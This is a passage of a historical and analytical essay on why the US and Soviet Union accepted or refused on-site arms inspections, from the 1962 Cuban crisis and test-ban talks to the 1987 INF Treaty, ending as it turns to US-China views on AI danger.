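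For the two leaders personally, this comes close to a shared danger. Each thought nuclear weapons threatened both countries and had heard the other say so in private. But they disagreed about where the threat would come from. Reagan feared a future dictator with a few missiles, while Gorbachev feared an arms race with the United States, which he thought Reagan's defense against such a dictator would make worse. The Joint Chiefs and the NATO allies did not see nuclear weapons as the main danger, because they thought abolishing them would leave Western Europe exposed to Soviet conventional forces.

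Savranskaya and Blanton describe the road to the INF Treaty as one of learning about nuclear weapons and building trust. The summit is better evidence of learning than of trust. Gorbachev had learned that Reagan was sincere about disarmament and had voters and critics to satisfy, but he did not trust Reagan to share SDI or to stay within a loosely worded treaty. Reagan told Gorbachev that each side mistrusted the other but that the evidence was "all on our side", citing Marx and the Soviet missiles sent to Cuba. According to the Soviet record, Reagan told Gorbachev as they parted that he thought Gorbachev had not wanted an agreement anyway.

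Inspection appealed to Reagan and Gorbachev partly because they trusted each other so little, and each could offer it without taking the other's word for anything. Gorbachev had said he expected the United States to accept the same measures, but in their meetings neither leader discussed which American factories or bases Soviet inspectors would enter.

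## Why Washington narrowed its inspection demands in 1987

In March 1987, American negotiators presented a plan for checking compliance with a treaty on medium-range missiles, and for the first time spelled out where Soviet inspectors could go. The plan would have stationed Soviet inspectors at American plants and let others demand entry to almost any site where missiles might be hidden. The Reagan administration withdrew much of it in August, when Moscow was by then asking for wide access of its own.

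### The American plan of March

The American draft treaty of 4 March followed the Reykjavik formula, which removed medium-range missiles from Europe and left each side 100 warheads elsewhere. The verification terms came eight days later because allied governments had objected to them. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the terms required each side to declare every place where it kept or handled the missiles, and to keep them nowhere else. Inspectors would watch missiles being destroyed, visit declared sites at short notice and monitor some of them continuously. They could also make short-notice visits to suspect sites, which were undeclared places where the other side thought the host might be hiding missiles.

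Under the American plan, the host country would have no right to refuse an inspection, an official told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts*). Soviet inspectors could in principle ask to see the CIA's headquarters, but the official expected them not to, because the Americans would then ask to see the KGB's. About 200 inspectors from each side would live in the other country, at between six and 14 sites. Few American officials thought Moscow would accept the whole package.

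### What Moscow offered in April

The two delegations kept talking until 26 March. The Soviets asked many questions about the American plan but said almost nothing about their own position. Gorbachev was more forthcoming. Peace Magazine's *Gorbachev's Vision* reported that in Prague in April he said inspectors should visit missile bases, test sites and production plants. On 14 April he told Shultz he would accept very thorough verification. The National Security Archive (2019), summarizing the record of that conversation, judges that his offer went beyond what Washington was prepared to do. It also says Moscow surprised the Americans by accepting their "any time and place" proposal.

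The draft treaty that Soviet negotiators presented on 27 April was narrower. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that it included most of the American measures in some form, but not inspections of suspect sites or inspections to check each side's initial count of its missiles. The agency was writing for senators and had reason to stress American leadership, but a Pentagon official had said much the same in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet A-Arms Verification Idea Seems Near U.S. Views*, a week or so after the Soviets presented the draft. He found it remarkable that the Soviets had adopted so many American concepts, but said they had ignored both suspect sites and continuous monitoring of missile factories.

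In other places the Soviet draft went further than the American one. Alexei Obukhov, the deputy leader of the Soviet delegation, said it would open depots, factories, test ranges and military bases to inspection, including bases in third countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal*. It also covered privately owned factories, while the American demand for suspect-site visits covered facilities the two governments owned or operated. In the 1984 chemical weapons talks, Soviet diplomats had complained that similar terms would exempt private American companies.

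By June the Soviets were demanding access to American bases anywhere in the world. The Los Angeles Times' *New Soviet Plan May Delay Arms Pact* noted that this could include Guantanamo Bay in Cuba. They also wanted to visit any site, American-owned or not, in the areas of Western Europe where American missiles stood. They said publicly that their approach was the more intrusive one, but in Geneva they had presented only a single article outlining it and could not explain important parts of it.

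The documents show that in the spring the American plan was more intrusive than the Soviet one. Only the American text let inspectors visit undeclared sites on suspicion inside the Soviet Union or the United States and stationed them at factories. The Soviet demands covered more countries, but access to American bases abroad would not have opened any sites inside the Soviet Union. The National Security Archive's judgment fits what Gorbachev told Shultz better than it fits the text his negotiators presented two weeks later. It also fits the two sides' positions in the autumn, after Washington had cut its own plan.

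### The August retreat

On 22 July Gorbachev agreed to give up the last 100 warheads, along with all Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km. The treaty would now ban a whole class of weapons instead of limiting it.

In August, American negotiators presented a smaller inspection plan that dropped the request to station inspectors at missile plants and called for far fewer surprise visits to suspect sites. Phyllis Oakley, a State Department spokeswoman, denied that the government had softened its position and said that a total ban left fewer opportunities to cheat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. The day before, unnamed officials had said that the main reason was opposition from American intelligence agencies and European allies, and that the total ban came second. Their account appeared in a Washington Post story, which the Los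 Angeles Times ran as *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say*.

### Is a ban easier to check than a limit?

Oakley's argument was serious. Under the March formula the Soviet Union would have kept about 33 SS-20s, with the crews, spare parts and factory to support them. An inspector who found an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was one of the permitted 33. Under a ban, any missile found after the deadline for destroying them would prove a violation, and the Soviets could not use legal production or test flights to hide illegal ones. American negotiators had already told the Soviets in April that giving up the last 100 warheads would simplify verification, so officials did not invent the argument in August to excuse a retreat.

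A ban does not make hidden missiles easier to find, and a hidden missile matters more once the other side has none. Frank Carlucci, the national security adviser, told defence writers in the summer of 1987 that "we don't know how many hidden missiles" the Soviets might have. Suspect-site visits were the part of the March plan meant to find such missiles.

The argument was weakest on factories. Oakley said that resident inspectors would be unnecessary because the Soviets would have to dismantle the missile plants. But Carlucci had also said there was evidence that the Soviets made the SS-20 in the same plant as the SS-25, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1987). That plant would stay open because the SS-25 was an intercontinental missile outside the treaty. In September American officials still thought the Soviets were most likely to cheat by making banned missiles in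 factories for longer-range ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact Would Create Most Intrusive Scheme Ever to Monitor Compliance*. The change to a total ban does not explain why Washington gave up resident inspectors at such a plant.

### Spies and company secrets

The CIA, the FBI, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency wanted to keep Soviet inspectors away from any place where they might see intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Carlucci said the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American plants was dividing the intelligence community, parts of which wanted exemptions. One plan under discussion would have given the host country only two hours' notice of an inspection and placed six teams of 100 inspectors in each country. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, said the Soviets must not use verification to learn about technology unconnected with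 arms agreements.

Some intelligence officials had doubted the value of inspection well before Moscow accepted it. In August 1985 a CIA official sent the agency's director a copy of Shearer's study, with a note asking why the United States would want agreements so sweeping that they needed inspectors, with a party that was hostile and "neurotic about secrecy". In the spring of 1987 a spy scandal over the Marine guards at the American embassy in Moscow made inspection a more sensitive subject, and the Senate urged Shultz not to go to Moscow that April. The case later turned out to rest on false confessions that investigators had coerced.

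The fear of spying had some basis. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* reported a Soviet defector's account that officials touring American aircraft plants had worn shoes with adhesive soles to pick up metal filings, which revealed the alloys in use. Only a few buildings at the General Dynamics plant in San Diego made launchers for the banned cruise missiles, but a Pentagon official said inspectors could enter every building there. Officials worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and computers, and experts thought even an efficient factory layout would be useful to the Soviets.

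Private ownership also raised a legal question. Senator Dale Bumpers said in March that Congress would have to pass a law before Soviet inspectors could enter private plants, though Pentagon officials doubted that a law was needed. Most of the warnings about company secrets came from officials and outside experts, so it is less clear how hard the companies themselves lobbied.

American officials also thought the two sides would use inspectors differently. A senior Pentagon official expected Soviet inspectors to spend little time looking for violations and more time looking for secret programmes, because so much about American weapons was already public. American inspectors would have more to check. William Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, thought American openness worked in Washington's favour. He expected the Soviets to gather more information than the Americans but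 get no more use from it. Some other specialists thought the Soviets would gain slightly more because American technology was better, but most saw no obvious advantage for either side.

### The allied host countries

The American missiles were based, or soon would be, in Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany. None of these countries would be a party to the treaty, but all would have to admit Soviet officers. Britain and West Germany had objected to the inspection terms before Washington presented them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). In August they objected again, this time to Soviet visits to suspected missile sites near their sensitive bases. The Soviet demand for access to any site in the deployment areas must have increased their concern.

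Washington and its allies did not want these governments to negotiate directly with Moscow over a treaty between the superpowers. The United States therefore signed a separate agreement with the five in Brussels, three days after the treaty was signed. Each of the five also exchanged diplomatic notes with the Soviet Union, consenting to inspections on its territory.

### Weighing the reasons

Fear of losing American and allied secrets probably did more to shrink the plan than the logic of a total ban. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's own paper, after July the government weighed Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property" against the benefits of visiting suspect sites, and decided that inspection short of "anywhere, anytime" served American interests better. If the ban alone had made those visits unnecessary, the government would have had nothing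 to weigh. The ban still mattered because it reduced the benefits of the visits and gave officials a respectable public reason to retreat.

In this argument, officials who wanted wide inspection talked about Soviet cheating, and those who wanted less talked about espionage and allied bases. Neither side said much about the risk of nuclear war. Reagan continued to call the American terms the most stringent in the history of arms control. In a statement on 14 September, he said that having no treaty was better than having one that could not be effectively verified (Reagan Library, 1987).

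### What the treaty allowed

The idea of factory monitors came back in the autumn. In October the Soviets said that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 were not interchangeable but looked alike, which meant that an inspector could not easily tell them apart by eye. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviets themselves then proposed that Americans permanently monitor Votkinsk, the plant in the Urals that had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25.

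American officials gave a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987). They said monitoring at Votkinsk was an American demand, which the Soviets accepted only in the last minutes of talks on 24 November. One official said the Soviets "thought we were just bluffing" and had expected Washington to drop the demand rather than admit Soviet inspectors to its own plants. Both accounts may be partly right, if the Soviets suggested the idea in October and then bargained over what they would get in return. The Soviets got a matching post at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made parts of the Pershing II.

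Each side could keep thirty inspectors at the other's plant. The inspectors stayed outside the production areas and checked what came out. They could image the inside of every missile canister that left and open up to eight a year to measure the stages.

Elsewhere, teams of ten could make between 10 and 20 short-notice visits a year for 13 years. They named the site only after landing in the country, which left the host a few hours to prepare. Soviet negotiators had at first wanted inspectors only to count the missiles that the host showed them. The final rules let inspectors look inside any structure or container big enough to hold a banned missile, missile stage or launcher. But inspectors could visit only places connected with the banned missiles. The final rules left out the right to inspect any suspicious site in the country, which Washington had demanded in March.

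The negotiators found a partial substitute for on-site inspection at the bases where the Soviets kept their SS-25s. Up to six times a year, the United States could ask the Soviets to open the garage roofs and roll the missiles out so that American satellites could photograph them. The photographs helped show, without an American officer entering the base, that no SS-20s were hidden there.

| | American plan, March | Soviet draft, April | American plan, August | Treaty, December |
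|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared suspect sites | Visits that the host could not refuse | None | Far fewer visits | None |
| Resident inspectors | About 200 a side, at 6 to 14 sites | None | None | 30 a side, at one plant each |
| American bases outside the five host countries | None | Open to inspection | None | None |

By the State Department's count, the treaty opened about 110 Soviet sites and 25 American sites to inspection. Thirteen of the American sites were in the United States and the rest were in Europe. The Soviet Union also had more missiles to destroy, 1,846 against 846.

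American intelligence had estimated that the Soviets had between 10 and 30 launchers for certain shorter-range missiles. In the data exchanged with the treaty, before any inspections took place, the Soviets declared 82 in operation. Satellites had missed most of a force that Moscow was legally free to build. This suggests that the worry about hidden missiles was reasonable, and that giving up visits to suspect sites was a real loss.

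### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation for bargains like this one. Building weapons is expensive, so two rivals could often both be better off if they agreed to build fewer. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government can prove it is not cheating by letting the other side look.

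In their view, the obstacle is that inspectors also see things unrelated to compliance. Inspection must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack or outcompete. Sometimes a visit that meets the first condition violates the second. An inspector checking a base for banned missiles also learns where its guards, radars and weak points are. When no level of access meets both conditions, no agreement is possible, even if both governments would like one.

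One of their examples is Iraq before the 2003 war. They argue that although Iraq had no banned weapons to hide, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow him. They find that during the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could watch from outside, and agreed to inspectors in the rare cases where they thought the secrets at risk were modest. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the same theory to monitoring AI training.

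A much simpler rule than their model captures the choice facing a single government. It accepts inspectors when

**harm avoided > secrets lost**

"Harm avoided" means how much an agreement with inspectors reduces the expected damage from some danger. "Secrets lost" means the damage the other side could do with what its inspectors learn. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose two governments face the same danger and agree about its size. It has a 10 percent chance of happening and would do each of them 100 units of harm. An agreement that lets inspectors go anywhere would cut the chance to 4 percent, which would spare each government 6 units of harm on average. The first government expects to lose secrets worth 4 units, so it accepts. The second has sensitive laboratories near the sites inspectors would visit and expects to lose 9 units, so it refuses. Both have judged the danger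 correctly and are sincere about it.

Two changes could persuade the second capital to accept the agreement. If the danger were twice as likely and inspectors still removed the same share of it, the agreement would save 12 units and both capitals would accept. Alternatively, the two sides could keep inspectors at the factory gates. This would protect most of the secrets but make cheating easier, so the likelihood of the danger might fall only to 5 percent.

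| Invented case | Harm avoided by each | Secrets lost by the first capital | Secrets lost by the second capital | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors go anywhere | 6 | 4 | 9 | Yes and no |
| Inspectors go anywhere, danger doubled | 12 | 4 | 9 | Yes and yes |
| Inspectors stay at the gates | 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes and yes |

In 1987 Washington narrowed its inspection demands to protect its own secrets, though its fear of nuclear war had not grown. It dropped its demand for inspections of suspect sites, which might have let Soviet inspectors see almost anything, and then accepted monitors at the edge of one plant. It set a similar limit that December at the Washington summit, in talks on long-range weapons. When Marshal Akhromeyev offered on-site inspection to count the bombs on each side's bombers, the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

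The simple rule leaves out part of Coe and Vaynman's theory. Losing secrets harms the inspected state, but it can also give the inspecting state such an advantage that it is tempted to break the agreement and use it. A government might therefore refuse inspectors even when the danger is great, because letting them in could create a new danger.

The theory also treats each country as a single decision-maker, which fits Washington in 1987 poorly. The CIA and the State Department valued the same secrets differently, and some of the secrets belonged to the British and the West Germans. Other scholars have seen such domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents can block an agreement only because inspection puts secrets at risk. The August retreat gives their reply some support, since the agencies that objected had the most to hide.

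Moscow's behaviour is harder to explain. Soviet military secrets were worth roughly as much in 1987 as in 1980, yet the Soviet Union opened about four times as many sites to inspectors as the United States did. Either Soviet leaders had come to expect much more from an agreement, or the people who decided what the secrets were worth had changed.

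## Causes other than danger, and an earlier danger that brought no inspectors

Fear of nuclear war is only one possible reason the Soviet government of 1987 gave up secrets that its predecessors had refused to risk. Historians also point to the cost of the arms race, Gorbachev's plans for reform at home, the officials he promoted and removed, and a change of mind among Soviet generals that began around 1970. Or Gorbachev may simply have wanted to call an American bluff. Some of these explanations would hold even if nobody in Moscow had feared a war, while others help explain how an existing fear came to change policy.

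### What Soviet generals knew by 1972

Years before the war scare, Soviet war planners had concluded that their army could not win a nuclear war in Europe. Warsaw Pact plans called for a fast advance westwards, and one had Czechoslovak troops reaching Dijon, in eastern France, in nine days. Official doctrine assumed an advance of 150 km a day. According to Colonel Vitaly Tsygichko, whose account Savranskaya and Blanton cite, a General Staff research group tested that assumption in studies in 1968 and 1972. The group found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 km a day and that most of them would die of radiation poisoning.

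The planners could not say this openly, because Communist Party doctrine required every official scenario for war with capitalism to end in victory. Savranskaya and Blanton see Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons as the first public sign of the new military thinking. The generals who drafted the plan had a professional reason to want these weapons gone, since a nuclear war would cancel the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops.

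These generals feared the weapon itself, and that fear shaped policy through their plan. But the studies gave no reason to admit foreign inspectors, and they were some fourteen years old when Gorbachev announced the plan. In between, the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20. Vitaly Kataev, a party official who dealt with the arms industry, recalled that a handful of senior men made that decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. The General Staff later resisted inspection at Stockholm. Much of this history comes from what retired officers said after the Cold War, because the General Staff's archives remain closed.

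### The cost of the arms race

According to Zubok's account in Boston Review, Gorbachev warned the Politburo before Reykjavik about a new round of the arms race. He said that Japan and West Germany might join their resources to America's and that the pressure on the Soviet economy would be "unbelievable". Chernyaev had written in his diary that January that the country could not revive until it was free of the arms burden. Both statements were private, so they are good evidence that cost mattered.

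The evidence that cost forced Gorbachev to accept inspectors is weaker. Soviet designers calculated that their countermeasures to SDI would cost only a tenth as much as the American programme. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev told the Politburo that "we should not touch our allocations for defense", though he was partly trying to calm the generals. Zubok finds serious budgetary pressure only by the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty.

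A government that is only short of money can cut its forces on its own, without inspectors. Gorbachev needed inspectors because he wanted the Americans to cut their forces too, and they would not do so without inspection. He wanted American cuts partly because he still saw American missiles as a threat. The economic explanation therefore competes with fear of nuclear war as a motive, but it still depends on Soviet fear of the United States.

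### Reform at home

Zubok considers Gorbachev's domestic programme much more important than the budget. Gorbachev wanted to raise living standards and restructure the economy, and the reformers around him thought Brezhnev's effort to match the American arsenal had blocked every earlier attempt at reform. By the end of 1986, according to Chernyaev, disarmament had gone from providing good external conditions for reform to driving it. For example, Gorbachev wanted support from Western scientists and peace campaigners, which gave him a reason to release political prisoners. That winter the KGB let Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile.

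This explains why Gorbachev was more willing than his predecessors to give up secrets for an agreement. The timing fits less well, because Zubok dates Gorbachev's decision to liberalize the political system to September 1986, after the Soviet delegate at Stockholm had accepted inspection. A Soviet leader also did not have to be a political reformer to support disarmament. Gromyko and Ligachev, who later took a conservative line on reform, backed Gorbachev's steps towards disarmament.

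Gorbachev's domestic programme doesn't rule out fear as a cause. Soviet leaders had said since the early 1980s that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet they kept building weapons. Gorbachev had the same fear, but he also had a programme at home that the weapons were obstructing.

### New officials and a weakened army

Gorbachev also changed his advisers. He promoted Shevardnadze, Yakovlev and Chernyaev. He and Shevardnadze gradually pushed aside Georgy Kornienko, who had helped draft the January plan but insisted on strict parity with the United States. Kokeyev and Androsov, both foreign ministry officials, attribute the whole "revolution" in Soviet disarmament policy to a new generation of politicians. The dispute over Stockholm had shown that a minister who listened to his negotiators could overcome the army's objections.

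Gorbachev was prepared to give up even the SS-23, a new missile the Soviets called the Oka. The army had tested it only to 400 km, below the range the treaty would cover, but in April 1987 Gorbachev and Shevardnadze agreed with George Shultz to include it. They kept Marshal Akhromeyev out of the meeting until the talk turned to strategic weapons, so in the next day's newspapers it looked as if he had approved. The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime".

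On 28 May Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane from Finland to Moscow and landed by the Kremlin. Gorbachev blamed the military leadership for letting him through. Sokolov resigned immediately, and Gorbachev replaced him with Dmitry Yazov, who was reluctant to fight over arms control. More than 150 officers were tried and lost their posts. By the end of 1988 Gorbachev had replaced the leaders of the defence ministry and the General Staff, and every commander of a military district.

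Rust's flight came too late to explain why Moscow accepted inspectors. Moscow had already accepted them at Stockholm, at Reykjavik and in its draft missile treaty. The military purge that followed the flight probably made it harder for opponents to undo these decisions, but officers kept bringing up the Oka missile until a week before the Washington summit, despite threats of party discipline.

Their case was also weaker than it looked. Papers for a meeting of senior officials in October 1987, where Akhromeyev was to present the item, gave the Oka's real range as up to 600 km and recommended not telling the Americans. Soviet officials were still willing to mislead Washington about a missile while they negotiated the most intrusive arms inspections up to that time.

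New officials could bring many ideas into policy, including fear of nuclear war. An article in the journal World Politics argues that the new thinking of Soviet foreign policy specialists mattered only when individuals promoted it and politics gave them an opportunity. That opportunity depended partly on the country's international situation. By that reasoning, danger and changes in personnel jointly shaped policy.

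### Calling the American bluff

Soviet diplomats were sometimes right to suspect that the West used inspection as a pretext. In 1962 the British government proposed a nuclear test ban with fewer inspections than Washington wanted. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an overview of its arms control documents from the Kennedy years, President Kennedy was fairly sure that the Soviets would reject any plan with inspections. He considered backing the British plan and letting Moscow take the blame for rejecting it.

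Gorbachev could expose such tactics by accepting inspection. In April 1986 he asked visiting American congressmen why their government did not "catch Gorbachev at his word" if his proposals were propaganda. Kokeyev and Androsov noted with some satisfaction that governments that had once insisted on inspectors now wanted to exempt certain areas. They said the Soviet Union would go as far as its partners would.

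Of the rival explanations, this one competes most directly with fear, because a government can call a bluff without being afraid. It accounts well for offers that Moscow expected Washington to refuse, including the January plan as the generals conceived it, but poorly for what happens once the other side accepts. When American negotiators retreated in August 1987, a government interested only in embarrassing Washington could have pointed this out and kept its own factories closed to inspectors. The Soviet Union instead accepted American monitors at Votkinsk.

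### Inspectors for Cuba

None of the changes under Gorbachev had happened in October 1962, when American officials discovered that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The missiles could destroy most American cities (Dorn and Pauk, *Unsung Mediator*, 2009). Kennedy sent warships to blockade the island, and both governments feared nuclear war was close. If danger alone could persuade governments to accept inspectors, it should have done so then.

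For a few days, the Cuban missile crisis seemed likely to bring inspectors. On 27 October 1962 Khrushchev proposed that people trusted by the UN Security Council check on the spot that Soviet missiles had left Cuba and American ones had left Turkey, provided the Cuban and Turkish governments agreed. Kennedy replied the same day that the Soviets should remove their weapons from Cuba under UN observation and supervision, in return for an American promise not to invade. On 28 October Khrushchev said UN representatives could verify the dismantling. He had agreed to let outsiders inspect Soviet nuclear missiles, though not on Soviet soil. The U.S. State Department later compiled extracts from the exchange.

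Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, refused to admit the inspectors. U Thant, the acting UN secretary general, went to Havana on 30 October but failed to persuade him. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 1585 from USUN*, American diplomats at the United Nations reported that Castro was furious with Khrushchev for promising verification. He would not allow inspectors even to look at what remained after the Soviets had gone, and he objected to UN reconnaissance flights. He said the UN could inspect on the high seas.

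Kennedy had offered to promise not to invade Cuba if the UN made adequate arrangements. The UN made no such arrangements, and in December Kennedy was still asking for adequate assurances that the weapons were gone and would not come back. American officials later said the understanding with Moscow was "never formally buttoned down".

Castro had more immediate reason than Kennedy or Khrushchev to fear an invasion, and he wanted the United States to end its blockade, its subversion and its flights over Cuba. UN inspectors would have checked a bargain that two larger powers had made about his territory. In 1987 Washington avoided a similar problem by getting the consent of the five European countries that hosted its missiles.

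### Three inspections or eight

The Cuban missile crisis also revived talks on a nuclear test ban. In his letter ending the confrontation, Kennedy wrote that "as we step back from danger" the two countries might make real progress on disarmament, and he gave priority to a test ban. Khrushchev wrote on 19 December 1962 that the end of the crisis had made it possible to solve this "far simpler question". Kennedy replied on 28 December, in a letter released in January (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963), that the two of them appeared to agree on the need to eliminate war. Each leader had now told the other that he saw nuclear war as a disaster for both, so the danger was fully shared, and much clearer than anything in the autumn of 1983.

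They still could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Distant instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explained the numbers in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Washington had wanted one inspection for every five unexplained tremors. Soviet scientists said their country had at most 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, so Washington had set a ceiling of 20 inspections, enough for 100 tremors.

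In early November 1962, days after the Cuban missile crisis, Dean told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that better instruments might reduce the number of inspections to between eight and ten a year. Kuznetsov offered two or three, apparently only at Soviet invitation. Dean answered that three a year would really give the United States only one, because using one would start a great debate over whether it could use the others, and it would never dare use the last. Kuznetsov replied that there could then be no agreement.

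| Date | Soviet offer, inspections a year | American demand, inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| November–December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None | None, for a ban that left out underground tests |

In December Khrushchev accepted two or three inspections a year, believing that Dean had offered to accept between two and four. Dean denied it, and the aide who was with him confirmed his figures. Even apart from that misunderstanding, the crisis had moved Khrushchev from refusing any inspections back to offering no more than he had in 1960.

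To ease the Soviet worry about spying, Kennedy wrote that the Soviets could take any reasonable precaution while moving inspectors to a site, as long as the inspectors could confirm they had reached the right place. Khrushchev replied on 7 January that inspection was in general unnecessary and that he had accepted a few visits only to get an agreement. He regarded more than three a year as close to espionage. The Stockholm agreement used much the same bargain as Kennedy's 24 years later.

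The two sides also disagreed about automatic seismic stations, which record tremors without a resident crew. Moscow would accept three on its territory, and Washington wanted seven. Kennedy objected that Moscow's proposed sites were outside the main earthquake zones, so the stations would detect tremors but not help much to identify them.

By February the two governments' proposed quotas differed by only four inspections. Dean's argument explains why that gap mattered more than it seems to. Inspections discourage cheating only if the inspecting side can use one without running out, and a very small quota leaves none in reserve. American officials also had to satisfy the Senate. According to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, Western governments also feared that weak controls would set a bad precedent for later treaties. Moscow, which was still well behind in nuclear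 weapons, still objected to foreigners mapping its forces.

### A treaty that needed no inspectors

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of even two or three inspections, and the negotiators turned to a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States and Britain had drafted that treaty in August 1962, two months before the Cuban crisis, and had accepted that it would not need inspection. They signed it with the Soviet Union on 5 August 1963, three weeks after talks opened in Moscow.

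Each government could watch for such tests with its own instruments, known as national technical means. In practice the treaty relied on these, although Kokeyev and Androsov point out that its text contains no control provisions and does not mention monitoring. Underground tests, the kind that might have required inspectors, remained legal. According to the U.S. State Department summary, American agencies began preparing a series of more powerful underground tests the same month.

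Fear of nuclear war may have helped bring about the treaty, but it did not make either side accept the other's terms on inspection. An agreement without inspectors had already been proposed, so neither government had to choose between inspection and no treaty. The harm that inspectors could prevent was also fairly small. They would have made a ban on underground tests more reliable, but neither country would have given up any weapons, and another crisis like Cuba would have been just as dangerous.

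By 1987 that had changed. The two governments were negotiating to destroy missiles, some of them small enough to hide from satellites, and the United States would not sign without inspection. The Soviet Union also had rough nuclear parity. Because several things differed at once, one earlier case cannot show which mattered most. Parity alone was not enough, since the Soviet Union kept refusing inspectors long after reaching it.

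### Learning from failure

In *Political learning by doing*, the political scientist Janice Gross Stein (1994) argues that the direction of Soviet policy makes sense only in light of how Gorbachev came to understand the country's security, which he did largely by trial and error. She argues that neither a shift in power nor a new generation determines what a government will do. A Soviet Union that was falling behind might have made concessions, or it might have armed faster and kept foreigners even further away.

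She says Gorbachev learned because he had few fixed opinions about security and listened to experts, and because his plans for reform gave him a strong motive to find something that worked. He then learned quickly from the failures of the January plan and the Reykjavik package, and in February 1987 he turned to the separate missile treaty that succeeded.

Gorbachev also learned from foreign leaders. When Margaret Thatcher visited Moscow in the spring of 1987, she told him that Soviet forces frightened Western Europeans, who remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Savranskaya and Blanton report that he repeatedly mentioned this to the Politburo. Gorbachev was learning that the other side was afraid of him, as Reagan had begun to learn in 1983. This gave Gorbachev a reason to let the West see what Soviet forces were doing.

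Stein's theory of learning also fits the earlier case. Zubok describes Khrushchev as obsessed with strategic weapons, and Khrushchev had no domestic programme that depended on opening the country to foreign officers. The Cuban crisis frightened him and convinced him that the superpowers should negotiate, but it did not change his view of inspectors. The theory is hard to disprove, though, because a leader who changes policy for political advantage can look like one who has changed his mind.

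### Offers that a cheat would not make

Even a leader who has learned to value openness must convince a suspicious rival that he means it. According to the political scientist Andrew Kydd's theory of reassurance, a promise alone is not enough, because a government planning to cheat can make the same promise as an honest one. A risky step is more convincing, but only if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

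A much simpler example than Kydd's model, with invented numbers, shows how inspection can work as such a step. An honest government values a missile treaty at 10 units and expects to lose secrets worth 6 if inspectors can go almost anywhere, so it offers to admit them. A cheating government hopes to gain 12 units by hiding missiles while its rival disarms. With inspectors almost everywhere, it has only a one-in-four chance of success, so it can expect to gain 3 units and lose secrets worth 6. It therefore keeps its borders closed, so the rival can infer that a government offering such inspections is probably honest.

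If the offer is instead for two visits a year, by invitation only, the loss of secrets falls to 1 unit and the cheat's chance of hiding its missiles rises to three in four, which makes the expected gain 9. Both governments would make this offer, so the rival learns nothing from it. Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections had this weakness, whatever his intentions, and so did the January 1986 programme, which named no site.

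Gorbachev's later steps required larger sacrifices. He gave up the Oka missile although many of his officers thought it fell outside the treaty, and he agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The theory explains why such steps could reassure Washington better than a speech, but the fear of war and the domestic programme are still needed to explain why he wanted to reassure it.

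### How much trust a host needs

Wheeler, Baker and Considine argue in *Trust or verification?* (2016) that accepting verification is itself an act of trust, because the host government makes itself vulnerable and does so only after coming to see its opponent as more trustworthy. For the government that sends the inspectors, inspection is largely a substitute for trust, as it is often described.

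If they are right, fear of nuclear war gave Soviet leaders a reason to want an agreement, while fear of an American attack made inspectors look dangerous. A government would then be most likely to open its territory to inspectors when it feared the weapons a great deal and its rival somewhat less. Chernyaev's diary for January 1986 suggests that Gorbachev was moving toward that combination of fears. Chernyaev thought Gorbachev had recognized that "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally".

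That was one admiring aide's impression, and the same year Gorbachev called the Pershing II a gun held to the Soviet Union's temple. He certainly still feared the United States when his delegate accepted inspection at Stockholm that August. But the Stockholm rules kept inspectors out of military installations, so they required little trust. By early 1987, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, his circle's fear of SDI as a first-strike weapon had faded, and two summits had given them some confidence in Reagan. The treaty they then negotiated let American inspectors into missile bases. Khrushchev had dreaded nuclear war too, but he faced a much stronger American arsenal and had far less reason to believe that Washington would never use it against him.

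## How far the American and Chinese governments share a sense of AI danger

In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. The American and Chinese governments have made no such joint declaration about AI. By December 2026 they had a pledge about nuclear weapons, an agreement to warn each other of AI incidents, and a growing number of separate statements. Officials on both sides say that people must stay in control of AI, but they say much less about what they fear would happen if people lost that control.

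### The nuclear pledge of 2024

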